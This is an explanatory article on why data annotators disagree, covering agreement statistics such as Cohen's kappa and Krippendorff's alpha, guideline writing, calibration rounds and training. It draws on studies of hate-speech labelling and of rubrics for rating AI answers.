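# How guidelines, training, fatigue and pay affect annotator disagreement

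## What annotator agreement measures, and which disagreement is procedural

Annotators label data used to train or test computer systems. For example, they mark which product reviews are favourable, which posts are abusive, or which of two answers from an AI system is better. Projects often give the same item to more than one annotator, and the labels often differ. Annotator agreement is the degree to which those labels match, and research teams rely on it heavily as a sign of quality. Some disagreement comes from how a project organised the work, such as unclear instructions, too little practice, haste, tiredness or poor pay, but some would remain however the work was organised.

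In a preference comparison, an annotator judges which of two or more AI outputs is better. For example, a user writes that a landlord is keeping their deposit and asks what to do. The first answer is four sentences long and tells the user to send a written demand within 30 days. The second fills a page, covers several kinds of tenancy and ends with advice to see a lawyer. One annotator picks the short answer and another picks the long one.

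The two annotators could have disagreed for several reasons. The guidelines (the written instructions for the task) may have put completeness above brevity, and the first annotator missed that line. One of them may have clicked the wrong button. The first annotator may have been five hours into a shift and only skimmed the page-long answer. The user never named a country, so perhaps neither annotator could tell whether the 30-day deadline is right. Or both may have read everything carefully and want different things from an answer, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as an example of a task with no single correct preference. These causes look the same in the finished dataset, which records one vote from each annotator.

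The right remedy depends on why annotators disagree. A team can rewrite a confusing instruction or shorten a shift, but mistaking the cause can do harm. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which managers blamed annotators for low agreement and refused to pay large numbers of them, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or unanswerable items.

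A lasting difference in values is a bigger problem, because it limits how far human labels can serve as a single standard. As *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes, developers usually train AI systems on preferences by pooling everyone's comparisons, fitting a reward model to them (a second model that gives each output one score) and training the system to score highly. If 60% of careful annotators want the short answer and 40% the long one, a single score has to favour one group. Expertise does not necessarily help. In tests of mental-health AI, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) traced experts' disagreements to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile.

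### Procedural and residual disagreement

Procedural disagreement is disagreement that would disappear if the same people judged the same items under a better procedure, and residual disagreement is what would remain. The two are easier to tell apart with a list of causes. Harvey and colleagues identified five sources of disagreement from 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers who had run or worked on annotation projects. The table applies these sources to the deposit question.

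| Source of the problem | In the deposit example | Repair that Harvey and colleagues suggest | Procedural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions | A skipped line, a wrong click, a tired skim | Retrain, give feedback, or remove the annotator | Yes |
| Ambiguity: the instructions leave the answer open | Nothing in the guidelines about length | Improve the instructions or the set of labels | Yes |
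| Impossibility: the item lacks the information | No country, so no way to check the deadline | Process the data again, or drop the item | Only if the missing information exists |
| Subjectivity: the answer depends on values or beliefs | One annotator wants speed, the other thoroughness | Improve the instructions or the set of labels | Mostly not |
| Identity: the wrong kind of annotator gave the label | Someone pasted the item into a chatbot and copied its choice | Remove the annotator | Outside the definition, since the people change |

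If the team adds "prefer the shorter answer" to the guidelines, the two annotators in the fourth row will agree without either of them changing their mind. If the labels are supposed to record the developer's own standard, the new rule is a better procedure and the earlier disagreement was procedural. If they are supposed to record what users want, the rule hides what the project set out to measure. The meaning of "better" in the definition therefore depends on what the labels are for, which no agreement statistic can determine.

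### The agreement rate and the correction for chance

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is simple to compute but easy to misread, because annotators who guess also match some of the time. Two annotators who toss a coin for every comparison will agree on about half of them.

Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what guessing would produce. The best-known measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

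kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the amount by which the annotators' agreement exceeds chance agreement, divided by the most it could have exceeded it. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance. To calculate chance agreement, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, one multiplies, for each label, the share of items to which the first annotator gave it by the share to which the second did, then adds up the products.

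Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of items. In the first task they choose between answers A and B, and each of them picks A half the time:

chance = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50

kappa = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

In the second task they mark posts as harmless or abusive, and each of them calls 90% of the posts harmless:

chance = (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

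Raw agreement is the same, but kappa falls by almost half. Kappa can fall much further. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of the form of summaries, even though the ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. Nearly all the ratings were in one category, so chance agreement was about as high as observed agreement.

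Statisticians dispute whether this is a fault in kappa. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objects that the formula estimates guessing from every label in the data, as though the annotators had guessed all of them. Kraemer and others reply that high reliability is very hard to reach when the cases are nearly all alike. An older coefficient, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, assumes that guessers use every label equally often. Both tasks above score 0.80 on S, using the formula in James's *Counting on Consensus* (2026).

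The low kappa on the second task seems reasonable given the counts. Each annotator marks 10 of the 100 posts as abusive. If they agree on 90 posts, they both call 85 harmless and only 5 abusive. When one annotator flags a post, the other agrees half the time. That is a concern for a project meant to find abusive posts, even with 90% overall agreement.

### Comparing tasks with different numbers of options

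The number of options also changes the chance term. Annotators who guess evenly between two options match half the time; with five options, they match a fifth of the time. An agreement rate of 60% therefore gives a kappa of 0.20 in a two-option task and 0.50 in a five-option one. Comparing only the raw rates would make a weak result look equal to a moderate one.

For more than two annotators, researchers mostly use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Fleiss' kappa is based on the share of annotator pairs who agree on each item, averaged over all items. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be computed when some labels are missing, and on an ordered scale it can count a one-point gap as a smaller disagreement than a four-point gap.

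A real case comes from Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, a survey of how papers in natural language processing (NLP) report their annotation. The team first coded a small set of papers by hand, with two people working independently on each. On three of their questions the two people matched at exactly the same rate, 66.2%:

- whether the paper's authors had filtered the annotations after collection (yes or no): alpha 0.194
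- whether they had released usable guidelines (yes or no): alpha 0.328
- who the annotators were (five options): alpha 0.518

Working back through the formula, chance alone would have produced matches on roughly 58%, 50% and 30% of the tasks.

Correcting for chance makes such figures more comparable, but not fully comparable, because kappa and alpha still depend on how common each label is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong, but James notes that researchers have never universally accepted such thresholds and that scores from different coefficients are not always comparable.

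### Retest agreement

Agreement between two annotators cannot distinguish a consistent difference in standards from random mistakes. Retest agreement, which measures how often one annotator gives the same item the same label on a second occasion, can help. The standard method, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes it, is to send some items back to the same annotators after a delay. Researchers rarely do this, and it takes time and money. Repeating the task can also make annotators careless. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and others, who found retest figures in just 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

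When researchers do check, they find that annotators are often inconsistent with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reports from the same group's work that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, two people with identical standards and the same tendency to slip would also disagree with each other about a quarter of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) used a looser check, comparing the scores each annotator gave to pairs of similar prompts in PRISM, a dataset of human preference scores. The median annotator's scores conflicted by 15 points or more on over half the pairs, though some of those gaps may be reasonable because the prompts were not identical.

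Annotators can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how alike two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was low, with an alpha of 0.373. When the same annotators saw a pair again after a substantial delay and in reversed order, their ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the question. Changes this small make carelessness and fatigue unlikely explanations for the disagreement. It could still be procedural, because an annotator who misreads an instruction once will probably misread it the same way again. High retest agreement therefore can't distinguish unclear guidelines from different values.

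Pooling labels does not remove this difficulty. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a dataset of emotion-labelled text in 28 languages, distinguishes agreement between annotators from the reliability of the combined label. That reliability tends to rise as each item gets more annotations. Suppose 60% of a population prefers the short answer about the deposit. Two people drawn at random agree 52% of the time, while the majority of a panel of 101 prefers the short answer about 98% of the time. The pooled label is very stable even though 40% of the population disagrees with it.

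### Agreement, accuracy and validity

Accuracy is agreement with a known answer. Teams measure it with gold items, whose labels they set in advance. Two annotators can agree completely and both be wrong. Suppose they are checking whether a news summary matches its article. The article reports 40 job losses at one factory, but the summary reports 40 at every factory. Because the summary reads smoothly, both annotators skim it and wrongly mark it "correct".

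A label is valid if it measures what its users think it measures, and a dataset can pass both earlier tests without having valid labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a bias towards long answers, which look more helpful, among the common errors in preference data. If the annotators and the people who wrote the gold items share that bias, agreement and measured accuracy will both be high, but the "helpful" label will partly measure length.

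Efforts to raise agreement can lower validity. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Interruptions made it hard to decide whether an exchange counted once or three times, so the team coded larger units of text to improve agreement. The team could then no longer count how often a lawyer repeated a claim about a woman's sexual wishes, though the researcher thought repetition affects how a listener takes the claim. Most of the interviewees who managed annotation still tried to reach high agreement, because outsiders expect it as proof that the labels are sound.

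Methodologists often say, as *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) does, that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Reliability plainly does not guarantee validity, and it is necessary where each item has one true label. But where the aim is to record what people prefer, a 60–40 split may be the valid result, and a procedure that produced unanimity would then be faulty.

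### What published studies report about their annotation

Readers need to know how the annotation was done to judge whether a low kappa came from the task or the procedure. Kunilovskaya and colleagues measured how often papers report this. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, to fill in a 26-part form for 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from ACL conferences and journals between 2018 and 2025. Papers named the source of the annotators for 90.4% of tasks and addressed their expertise for 86.5%, but mentioned training for only 18.7%. They released guidelines good enough to repeat the work from for 34.1% of tasks, and the share with such guidelines rose from 20.1% in 2018–2021 to 39.8% in 2022–2025. For about 60% of tasks the papers named no agreement measure, though that includes tasks with a single annotator, where agreement can't be measured.

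These rates are less precise than they look. Two human coders reached an alpha of only 0.328 on the guidelines question, so the 34.1% depends a good deal on what counts as usable guidelines. The team also found its papers by searching titles and abstracts for words about annotation, which probably favours authors who take the subject seriously. Annotators may have been trained even where a paper doesn't mention it.

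Even so, the gaps in reporting make published agreement figures hard to compare. If one paper reports a kappa of 0.45 for abusive posts and another reports 0.70, the second team may have had clearer instructions, a practice round, a more even mix of posts or easier posts, and readers usually cannot tell which. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that studies in which people judge the output of AI systems document their procedure less fully than studies that build datasets, so the problem is worse for those studies. A difference between two papers' kappas is therefore weak evidence about the effects of instructions, training or pay. An experiment that changes one of these and keeps the items the same provides far better evidence.

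## Writing the guidelines

Before a team writes any rules, it has to decide whether annotators should give their own opinions or apply a standard the team has set. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. Descriptive labelling works like a survey and records what each annotator thinks, which is what a researcher needs to learn what different people find hateful. In prescriptive labelling, annotators put their own views aside and apply the team's standard. A social media company needs labels of this kind if it has to enforce one content policy on everybody.

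In a prescriptive project, a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and the team should fix whichever it was. In a descriptive project, it may be a mistake or a difference of opinion that the team set out to record. Descriptive projects also need far more people. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. One toxicity study they cite, by Sap and others, collected labels from 641 people but covered only 15 examples.

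Many teams never decide whether annotators should apply a shared standard or their own judgement. One hate-speech dataset, by Talat and Hovy, came with 11 criteria, but several called for a personal judgement, such as whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. Two annotators who disagree about the hashtag may have understood the criterion differently or may have different politics. Preference comparisons have the same problem when annotators must choose the "more helpful" answer without a definition of the term. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) recommends first asking how people will use the system trained on the labels.

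### An experiment with three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful. The groups had different instructions:

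- The opinion group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had instructions to ignore what other people might think.
- The detailed-guidelines group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" They had instructions to disregard their own feelings, and a link to full guidelines.
- The short-definition group answered the same question about criteria, but had only a brief definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or targets people for belonging to one.

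The last column of the table works back through the kappa formula to the agreement that chance alone would have produced.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 | about 67% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | about 71% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | about 68% |

The opinion group's 73.9% agreement was only about seven points above chance. The detailed guidelines raised agreement by 20 points, while chance agreement hardly changed.

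The short-definition group was asked about criteria instead of feelings and was given a definition, but it agreed no more than the opinion group did. Its members also disagreed on much the same posts as the opinion group's. The high kappa therefore can't be explained just by the new question or by having any definition at all. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, even when the question asks for something else.

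The control is incomplete, however, because only the detailed group's prompt included the request to disregard personal feelings. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of that request from the effect of the guidelines. One sentence seems unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but it may have contributed. The experiment also can't show which part of the detailed guidelines raised agreement, since the group received definitions, explanations and examples together.

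An earlier study also suggests that a short definition does little to make annotations more reliable. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked two groups of internet users about potentially hateful messages and showed one group a definition first. Those who saw the definition partly aligned their opinions with it, but reliability did not improve and was very low overall.

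A typical project will probably see a smaller gain in agreement than the rise from 0.20 to 0.78. Röttger and colleagues wanted disagreement, so they used only posts that had split three earlier annotators two to one. An ordinary sample contains many posts that almost everyone labels the same way, and guidelines can't add much agreement there. The experiment also measured only agreement and did not check the labels against an expert's reading of the guidelines, so 20 people could in principle have shared the same misreading.

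A company enforcing a policy would therefore treat most of the disagreement in this experiment as procedural, while a researcher surveying opinion would treat it as the finding.

### Criteria for toxic language

Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, compared how annotators labeled 400 tweets with and without written criteria. Two graduate students marked whether each tweet was toxic or offensive, without being given a definition. They agreed on 76.5% of the tweets, with a kappa of 0.52. Two other graduate students used written criteria and agreed on 92.5%, with a kappa of 0.75.

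The criteria replace the single question with two smaller ones. Annotators decide whether the tweet explicitly targets other people, and they rate the aggression of its language as none, mild or intense. They add one point for each kind of openly aggressive expression, such as an insult or a swear word, and half a point for things that intensify it, such as a rhetorical question or a command. A tweet is toxic only if it targets someone and is at least mildly aggressive. For example, an earlier dataset labelled as offensive a tweet whose author swore about the results of their own curiosity. Under Hou's criteria, the swear word scores one point, which makes the tweet mildly aggressive, but the tweet is not toxic because its author attacks nobody.

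This comparison is weaker evidence than Röttger's experiment because the two pairs differed in more than their instructions. The two students who used the criteria both studied linguistics and had been trained to apply them. The other two had no training, and one of them studied marketing. Hou chose that pair to resemble the mixed crowd workers who had labelled the original data, which is reasonable for checking the old labels but doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria. The rise from 0.52 to 0.75 is the combined effect of criteria, training and more similar backgrounds.

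When Hou compared each student who used the criteria with each student who didn't, kappa was only 0.29 to 0.40, lower than within either pair. If the criteria had only prevented slips, it should have fallen between 0.52 and 0.75. The criteria seem to have changed what the students were judging, since "toxic" in the sense of an explicit attack on someone is narrower than "toxic or offensive" in the everyday sense.

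### Detailed schemes with low agreement

More detailed definitions do not always produce high agreement. In *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, Poesio and Vieira asked people to classify phrases beginning with "the" in Wall Street Journal articles. Such a phrase can refer to something already mentioned ("a rig ... the rig") or to something the reader can infer from an earlier mention ("the 80-year-old house ... the kitchen"). It can also introduce something new to the article, which readers may or may not already know about.

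In the first experiment, two linguistics students classified 1,040 phrases and reached a kappa of 0.68, or 0.73 without idioms. Poesio and Vieira then revised the scheme. They defined the categories by meaning instead of by surface features such as a repeated noun, and replaced a ranking of the categories with a series of questions to answer in order. They also split the category of new things in two, according to whether the average reader would know about them. Three students of other subjects classified 464 phrases under the new scheme. Kappa fell to 0.58, or 0.63 without the phrases the annotators had marked as doubtful.

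It would be wrong to conclude that the extra definition caused the fall, because the annotators and nearly all the articles changed too. Poesio and Vieira did some useful detective work on the reasons:

- When they merged the two categories they had split, kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.68.
- When they kept only two categories, phrases that refer back to something already mentioned and all others, it rose to 0.76.
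- Kappa ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 depending on the article, so the choice of articles mattered a great deal.

They also found very few plain mistakes. Most disagreements came from phrases that fitted more than one category. In an article about young Koreans who could not afford homes, "the government" could reasonably be read as something every reader knows about, since countries have governments, or as something the reader infers from the word "Koreans". More careful annotators would not have helped, but a rule for breaking ties might have. Merging the categories also raises agreement, but the labels then lose the distinction the researchers wanted to study.

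Splitting a judgement into many criteria can cause similar trouble. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' written answers on separate criteria in economics and medicine. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine, but the raters agreed more on the total score. Totals can match because a rater who is strict about sources and lenient about argument may give the same total as one who does the reverse. The total may be enough for a project that needs only an overall grade, but it hides disagreement about what was wrong with each answer.

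### Rubrics for judging AI answers

Annotators who get plenty of guidance can still show only modest agreement when they score AI answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), 15 native Korean speakers with degrees scored answers from 31 language models to 90 questions about Korean culture and society, on a scale of 1 to 5. They had a scoring rubric, a reference answer worth 5 points and a 30-minute training session with examples, and they had to justify each score. Two annotators scored each answer. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time, and differed by more 17.1% of the time.

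Those figures are better than guessing, but not by much. Two people who guess evenly among five scores give the same score 20% of the time and land within one point of each other 52% of the time. If the annotators used all five scores equally often, 52.2% exact agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.40. Agreement was highest on the worst answers and fell steadily towards the best, so annotators differed most over what makes an answer excellent, which a single reference answer may not settle. The rubrics were also fairly general, since questions of the same type shared one. Son and colleagues had no group that worked without a rubric, so agreement might have been much lower without one.

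The quality of a rubric matters as well as its presence. In *RubricBench* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers using two sets of rubrics, one written by people and one generated by Google's Gemini model. They picked the correct answer 92.0% of the time with the human-written rubrics and did worse with the generated ones. When Gemini did the judging, its accuracy was 83.0% with the human-written rubrics and 54.0% with the generated ones, which is little better than chance. Part of the human rubrics' advantage may come from how the benchmark defines "correct", which is matching its own reference choices. A person who shares the standard behind those choices will naturally write a rubric that leads to them.

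Teams also have to choose a rubric's layout. Annotators using a holistic rubric weigh all the criteria in one overall judgement, while those using an analytic rubric score each criterion separately, and the team then needs a rule for combining the scores. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared people with automated raters under both layouts. It combined the separate scores by Pareto dominance, under which one answer beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule reduced agreement between the automated raters and people. In one of three comparisons, the best rank correlation between people using the holistic rubric and automated raters using the analytic one was 0.40, while the worst with the rubrics swapped was 0.54. In the other two comparisons the gap was less than 0.01,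 so the effect may depend heavily on the material.

These two 2026 experiments varied the rubric people used to compare AI outputs, but their main results are about accuracy and agreement with machines. The evidence that detailed guidelines raise agreement between people is therefore stronger for hate speech than for preference comparisons.

### Writing and revising a rule

A team can rarely write good guidelines in one attempt, because it doesn't yet know which items will cause trouble. Teams usually write a draft, have at least two people label a pilot batch independently, and collect the items whose labels differ. They then add a rule or an example for each kind of disagreement and test the new version on fresh items. Testing on the pilot items again could make the guidelines look better than they are, because annotators remember the answers they discussed, and rules written to fit those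 items may not work on others.

Kumar, Reganti and colleagues (2018), in *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data*, describe one such revision. In their pilot, four annotators labelled about 500 social media posts as overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive or not aggressive, and chose a type of aggression, such as political or gendered. Agreement on the three main labels was poor, with an alpha of 0.49. The annotators' feedback pointed to two causes. The team had left most of the types undefined because they seemed self-explanatory, and had allowed only one type per post when many posts fitted several. The team wrote stricter definitions, allowed several types per post and ran a second test on about 1,100 posts.

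Agreement on the main labels in the second test was just over 72%. Kumar and colleagues treat this as a significant improvement, but a percentage and an alpha are not comparable. If the annotators used the three labels equally often, 72% corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.58. If 70% of the labels fell into one category and the rest divided evenly, the figure is about 0.40, which is worse than the pilot. The team had also moved from four annotators to a crowd of 77. The changes to the guidelines were sensible, but we can't tell from these figures how well they worked. A test of that would need to keep the measure and the type of annotator the same, and ideally have one group label the fresh items with the old guidelines while another uses the new ones.

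It is also hard to tell from labels alone which rule needs work. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024), two pairs of annotators applied 12 rules for telling subjective sentences from objective ones to 200 sentences from news articles. One pair labelled the sentences in the normal way. The other pair, who never saw the labels, picked the rule or rules that applied to each sentence, and the researchers converted these into labels afterwards.

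The two pairs reached fairly similar agreement on the labels. Alpha was 0.54 and 0.62 in the two batches for the pair who gave labels, and 0.46 and 0.58 for the pair who picked rules. Agreement on the rules was far lower, at 0.29 and 0.39. The pair who picked rules chose different ones for 115 sentences, but 66 of those sentences still got the same label. In an ordinary project, those 66 would have counted as agreement, hiding the annotators' different understandings of the sentences. The pair who gave labels said that they relied increasingly on their own criteria and looked at the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

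However, picking rules took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labels. A team could save time by asking annotators to pick rules only during the pilot, when it most needs to know which ones confuse people. If it has time to record rules throughout the project, it can use the record to find which items to label again when a rule changes, since labels made under the old version may be wrong.

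A single ambiguous item shows how a revision works. Annotators often differ over whether leaving something out counts as a factual error. *Autorubric* (2026) reports this as the typical cause of disagreement about factual accuracy when a second round of labelling checked the labels on 50 test items. Kappa for factual accuracy was 0.62, compared with 0.87 for naturalness. (The original labels came from the process that generated the items, so this is not a measure of agreement between two people.)

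Take the tenant from the earlier example, whose landlord is keeping the deposit. Suppose that, where the tenant lives, a landlord doesn't have to return a deposit until the tenant has supplied a new address in writing. The short answer tells the tenant to send a written demand. Everything in it is true, but it never mentions the address. The first version of the rule reads:

> Mark an answer as inaccurate if it contains a factual error.

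One annotator looks for a false statement, finds none and marks the answer accurate. Another thinks that advice with such a hole in it is wrong and marks it inaccurate. Both have followed the rule. After the pilot, the team rewrites it:

> Mark an answer as inaccurate if it contains a false statement, or if it leaves out something the reader needs to get the result they asked for. Do not count missing background or alternatives.

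A tenant who followed the short answer would send a demand the landlord could lawfully ignore, so under the second version both annotators should mark the answer inaccurate.

The team then tries the rule on new answers. One explains the written demand properly but doesn't mention the small claims court. It is still accurate because the court is an alternative. Another doesn't suggest keeping proof of postage. Without proof, the demand would still be valid, but the tenant might be unable to show that they had sent it. The rule doesn't settle whether the tenant "needs" the proof, so the team has to add an example or accept some disagreement.

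Teams could continue this process indefinitely. Röttger and colleagues point out that teams can only approximate guidelines that cover every case, and that long guidelines require more training and more time per item. The Facebook moderator guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 were 300 pages long. At some point, another rule reduces disagreement too little to justify the extra reading time and the lines annotators will miss.

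### Agreement by stipulation

The team in the deposit example could have written the opposite rule, telling annotators to judge accuracy only by what the answer states and to record anything missing under a separate heading for completeness. Both annotators would then have marked the short answer accurate. Either rule would make the annotators agree, but on opposite labels.

The main objection to prescriptive guidelines is that annotators may agree simply because the guideline writers have already decided the answer. If the writers have a bias, every annotator who follows the guidelines will repeat it. Detailed guidelines also remove a warning, since annotators with different biases would otherwise disagree and show the team that something is in dispute.

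Published guidelines for abusive language conflict. Under Hou's criteria, a tweet that refers to its target only indirectly, as ironic tweets often do, doesn't count as aimed at anyone and so can't be toxic. Kumar and colleagues have a category for covert aggression, which can include satire and rhetorical questions. A sarcastic post about a religious group could easily be labeled harmless in one dataset and aggressive in the other. An abuse detector trained on both datasets would get contradictory labels, even if each team's annotators agreed perfectly.

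Experimental evidence from AI judges also suggests that clearer rules can raise agreement without bringing labels closer to an independent standard. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a preregistered study, clarified the rubrics that several language models used to score text. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with expert ratings, the clarification increased the models' agreement with each other, including relative to a control rubric with random clauses. Their agreement with the experts did not detectably change (estimated difference −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench, a set of health questions, even the models' agreement with each other did not detectably change. People may respond to a clearer rubric differently from language models, but with either, a team that checks only agreement between annotators would not notice if the labels came no closer to the expert ratings.

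Röttger and colleagues reply that other people can read a written standard, challenge it and argue for a different one, which they can't do with a standard that exists only in an annotator's head. This seems right to me as a comparison between written and unwritten standards, because leaving the rules out doesn't remove bias.

Readers of Hou's paper can see how its criteria treat irony and decide not to use the labels where irony matters. An unwritten standard also biases the labels, but that bias is much harder to find from the labels alone.

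The reply depends on people being able to see the guidelines and object to them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers released usable guidelines for only about a third of annotation tasks. Röttger and colleagues themselves warn that the process can disregard minority views if marginalised people take no part in it. They also cite work by Sap and others in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels but did not eliminate it.

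A team can check for stipulation by combining the two approaches. It asks a varied group of people to label a sample of items by their own judgement, then compares the majority label for each item with the label that the guidelines produce. Where the labels differ, the guidelines are overriding the majority view, and the team should be able to explain why. A company enforcing its own policy can do this more easily than a team that wants to record what users prefer.

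## Training annotators and running calibration rounds

Annotators can read the same guidelines and still apply them differently. They usually don't notice, because each sees only their own labels. A calibration round reveals these differences before the main work starts. Annotators label the same batch, compare their labels with each other's or with a reference, and adjust their standards.

### The steps of a round

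Details differ between teams, but a full round goes roughly like this:

1. Every annotator labels the same batch alone. If they worked together, the first person to speak would influence the rest, and the team would never learn how they would have differed.
2. The coordinator calculates agreement and lists the items on which annotators split. If the batch includes gold items, the coordinator also checks each annotator against those.
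3. The coordinator gives each annotator feedback with reasons. Telling someone that a label was wrong corrects one item, while telling them which rule they missed may correct many.
4. The annotators discuss the split items, and each of them names the rule and the part of the text behind their label. The team records whether the cause was a slip, a gap in the guidelines or a difference of opinion.
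5. Every annotator labels a new batch alone, and the team measures agreement again.

The accuracy rule in the deposit example left open whether a tenant "needs" proof of posting the written demand, so it was unclear whether an answer that doesn't mention proof is inaccurate. In the discussion, one annotator explains that a tenant without proof may lose the dispute, and the other replies that the demand is valid either way. Neither has made a mistake. The team decides that "needs" covers only what makes the demand valid, and adds this answer to the guidelines as an example. The new batch includes an answer about cancelling a gym membership that doesn't mention keeping a copy of the letter. If both annotators mark it accurate, they have probably learned the principle and not just the verdict on the deposit answer.

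### Why agreement has to come from the new batch

Suppose two annotators agree on 35 of 50 items, then discuss the other 15 and settle 12 of them. Agreement on that batch rises to 94%. But if they took no general lesson from the discussion, they will still agree on only about 70% of the next batch. Most items in the main dataset will never be discussed, so agreement on the next batch before discussion is a much better guide to the dataset's quality. Agreement measured after discussion, such as the 95% that OpenAI's researchers reached, measures how much disagreement people can settle by talking.

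The team should also draw both batches at random from the same pool, because agreement will rise without any learning if the second batch happens to contain easier items. Even with random draws, agreement on small batches varies by chance. If true agreement is 70% throughout, the results from two batches of 50 items can easily differ by up to 18 points. With 400 items in each, the margin is about 6 points. To check whether the calibration round itself helped, the team can also give the new batch to a few annotators who haven't taken part in the round.

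In *Comprehensive Supersense Disambiguation of English Prepositions and Possessives*, Schneider, Hwang and colleagues (2018) measured agreement on text that the annotators had not practised on. The annotators gave words like "at" and "for" two labels, one for the word's usual function and one for its role in the sentence. In "Vernon works at Grunnings", for example, "at" has its usual function of marking a place, but its role is to introduce an employer. The team had developed its 75-page manual using online reviews and wanted to know whether it would work on *The Little Prince*, which is far more literary. Five annotators did three practice rounds on short passages and then labelled two other chapters. On average, two annotators agreed on 81.3% of the functions and 74.4% of the roles, although they had dozens of labels to choose from.

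These are good results, but we can't tell how much the practice rounds contributed, because there is no agreement figure from before them. All five annotators were researchers with advanced training in linguistics. One had learned the scheme only from the manual, and the team saw no obvious link between annotators' backgrounds and their agreement, so much of the agreement may be due to the manual.

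### Short training and long training

The broadest evidence on training comes from *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011), which pooled 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies in which people labelled word meanings, intonation or pronunciation. Two of the seven factors that influenced the reported agreement were whether annotators had training and how intensive it was.

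This finding is hard to turn into advice, because studies that train their annotators for weeks may also write better guidelines or hire more experienced people. The measure of training intensity was also crude, because few studies reported training hours. Bayerl and Paul counted anything from two days to several months as high intensity, along with any study that simply called its annotators well trained.

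An experiment can compare kinds of training directly. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked people on Mechanical Turk whether short passages came from a person or from GPT-3, then a leading language model. The passages were stories, news articles and recipes. One set of people had no training, and three others had a brief training session first:

- The instructions group read which features of a text might help, such as repetition, and which might mislead, such as spelling.
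- The examples group judged three practice passages and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each.
- The comparison group did the same with three pairs of passages, one human and one machine-written.

There were 130 people for each combination of training and type of text, and each of them judged five passages.

| Training | Accuracy | Krippendorff's alpha, by type of text |
|---|---|---|
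| None | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Instructions | 52% | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Examples | 55% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Comparison | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Only the examples produced a significant improvement, and only when Clark and colleagues combined all three types of text. Agreement stayed close to zero in every group and did not track accuracy. The highest alpha, 0.11, came from people who had read the instructions and were judging stories, but they were right half the time, no better than guessing.

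The examples did change how people approached the task. In samples of their explanations, the share of reasons about the text's content rose from 25% to 50%, while reasons about spelling, grammar and style became less common. People also became more confident, choosing "definitely" for about 65% of passages, compared with about 50% without training. If asked, they would probably have said that the training had helped.

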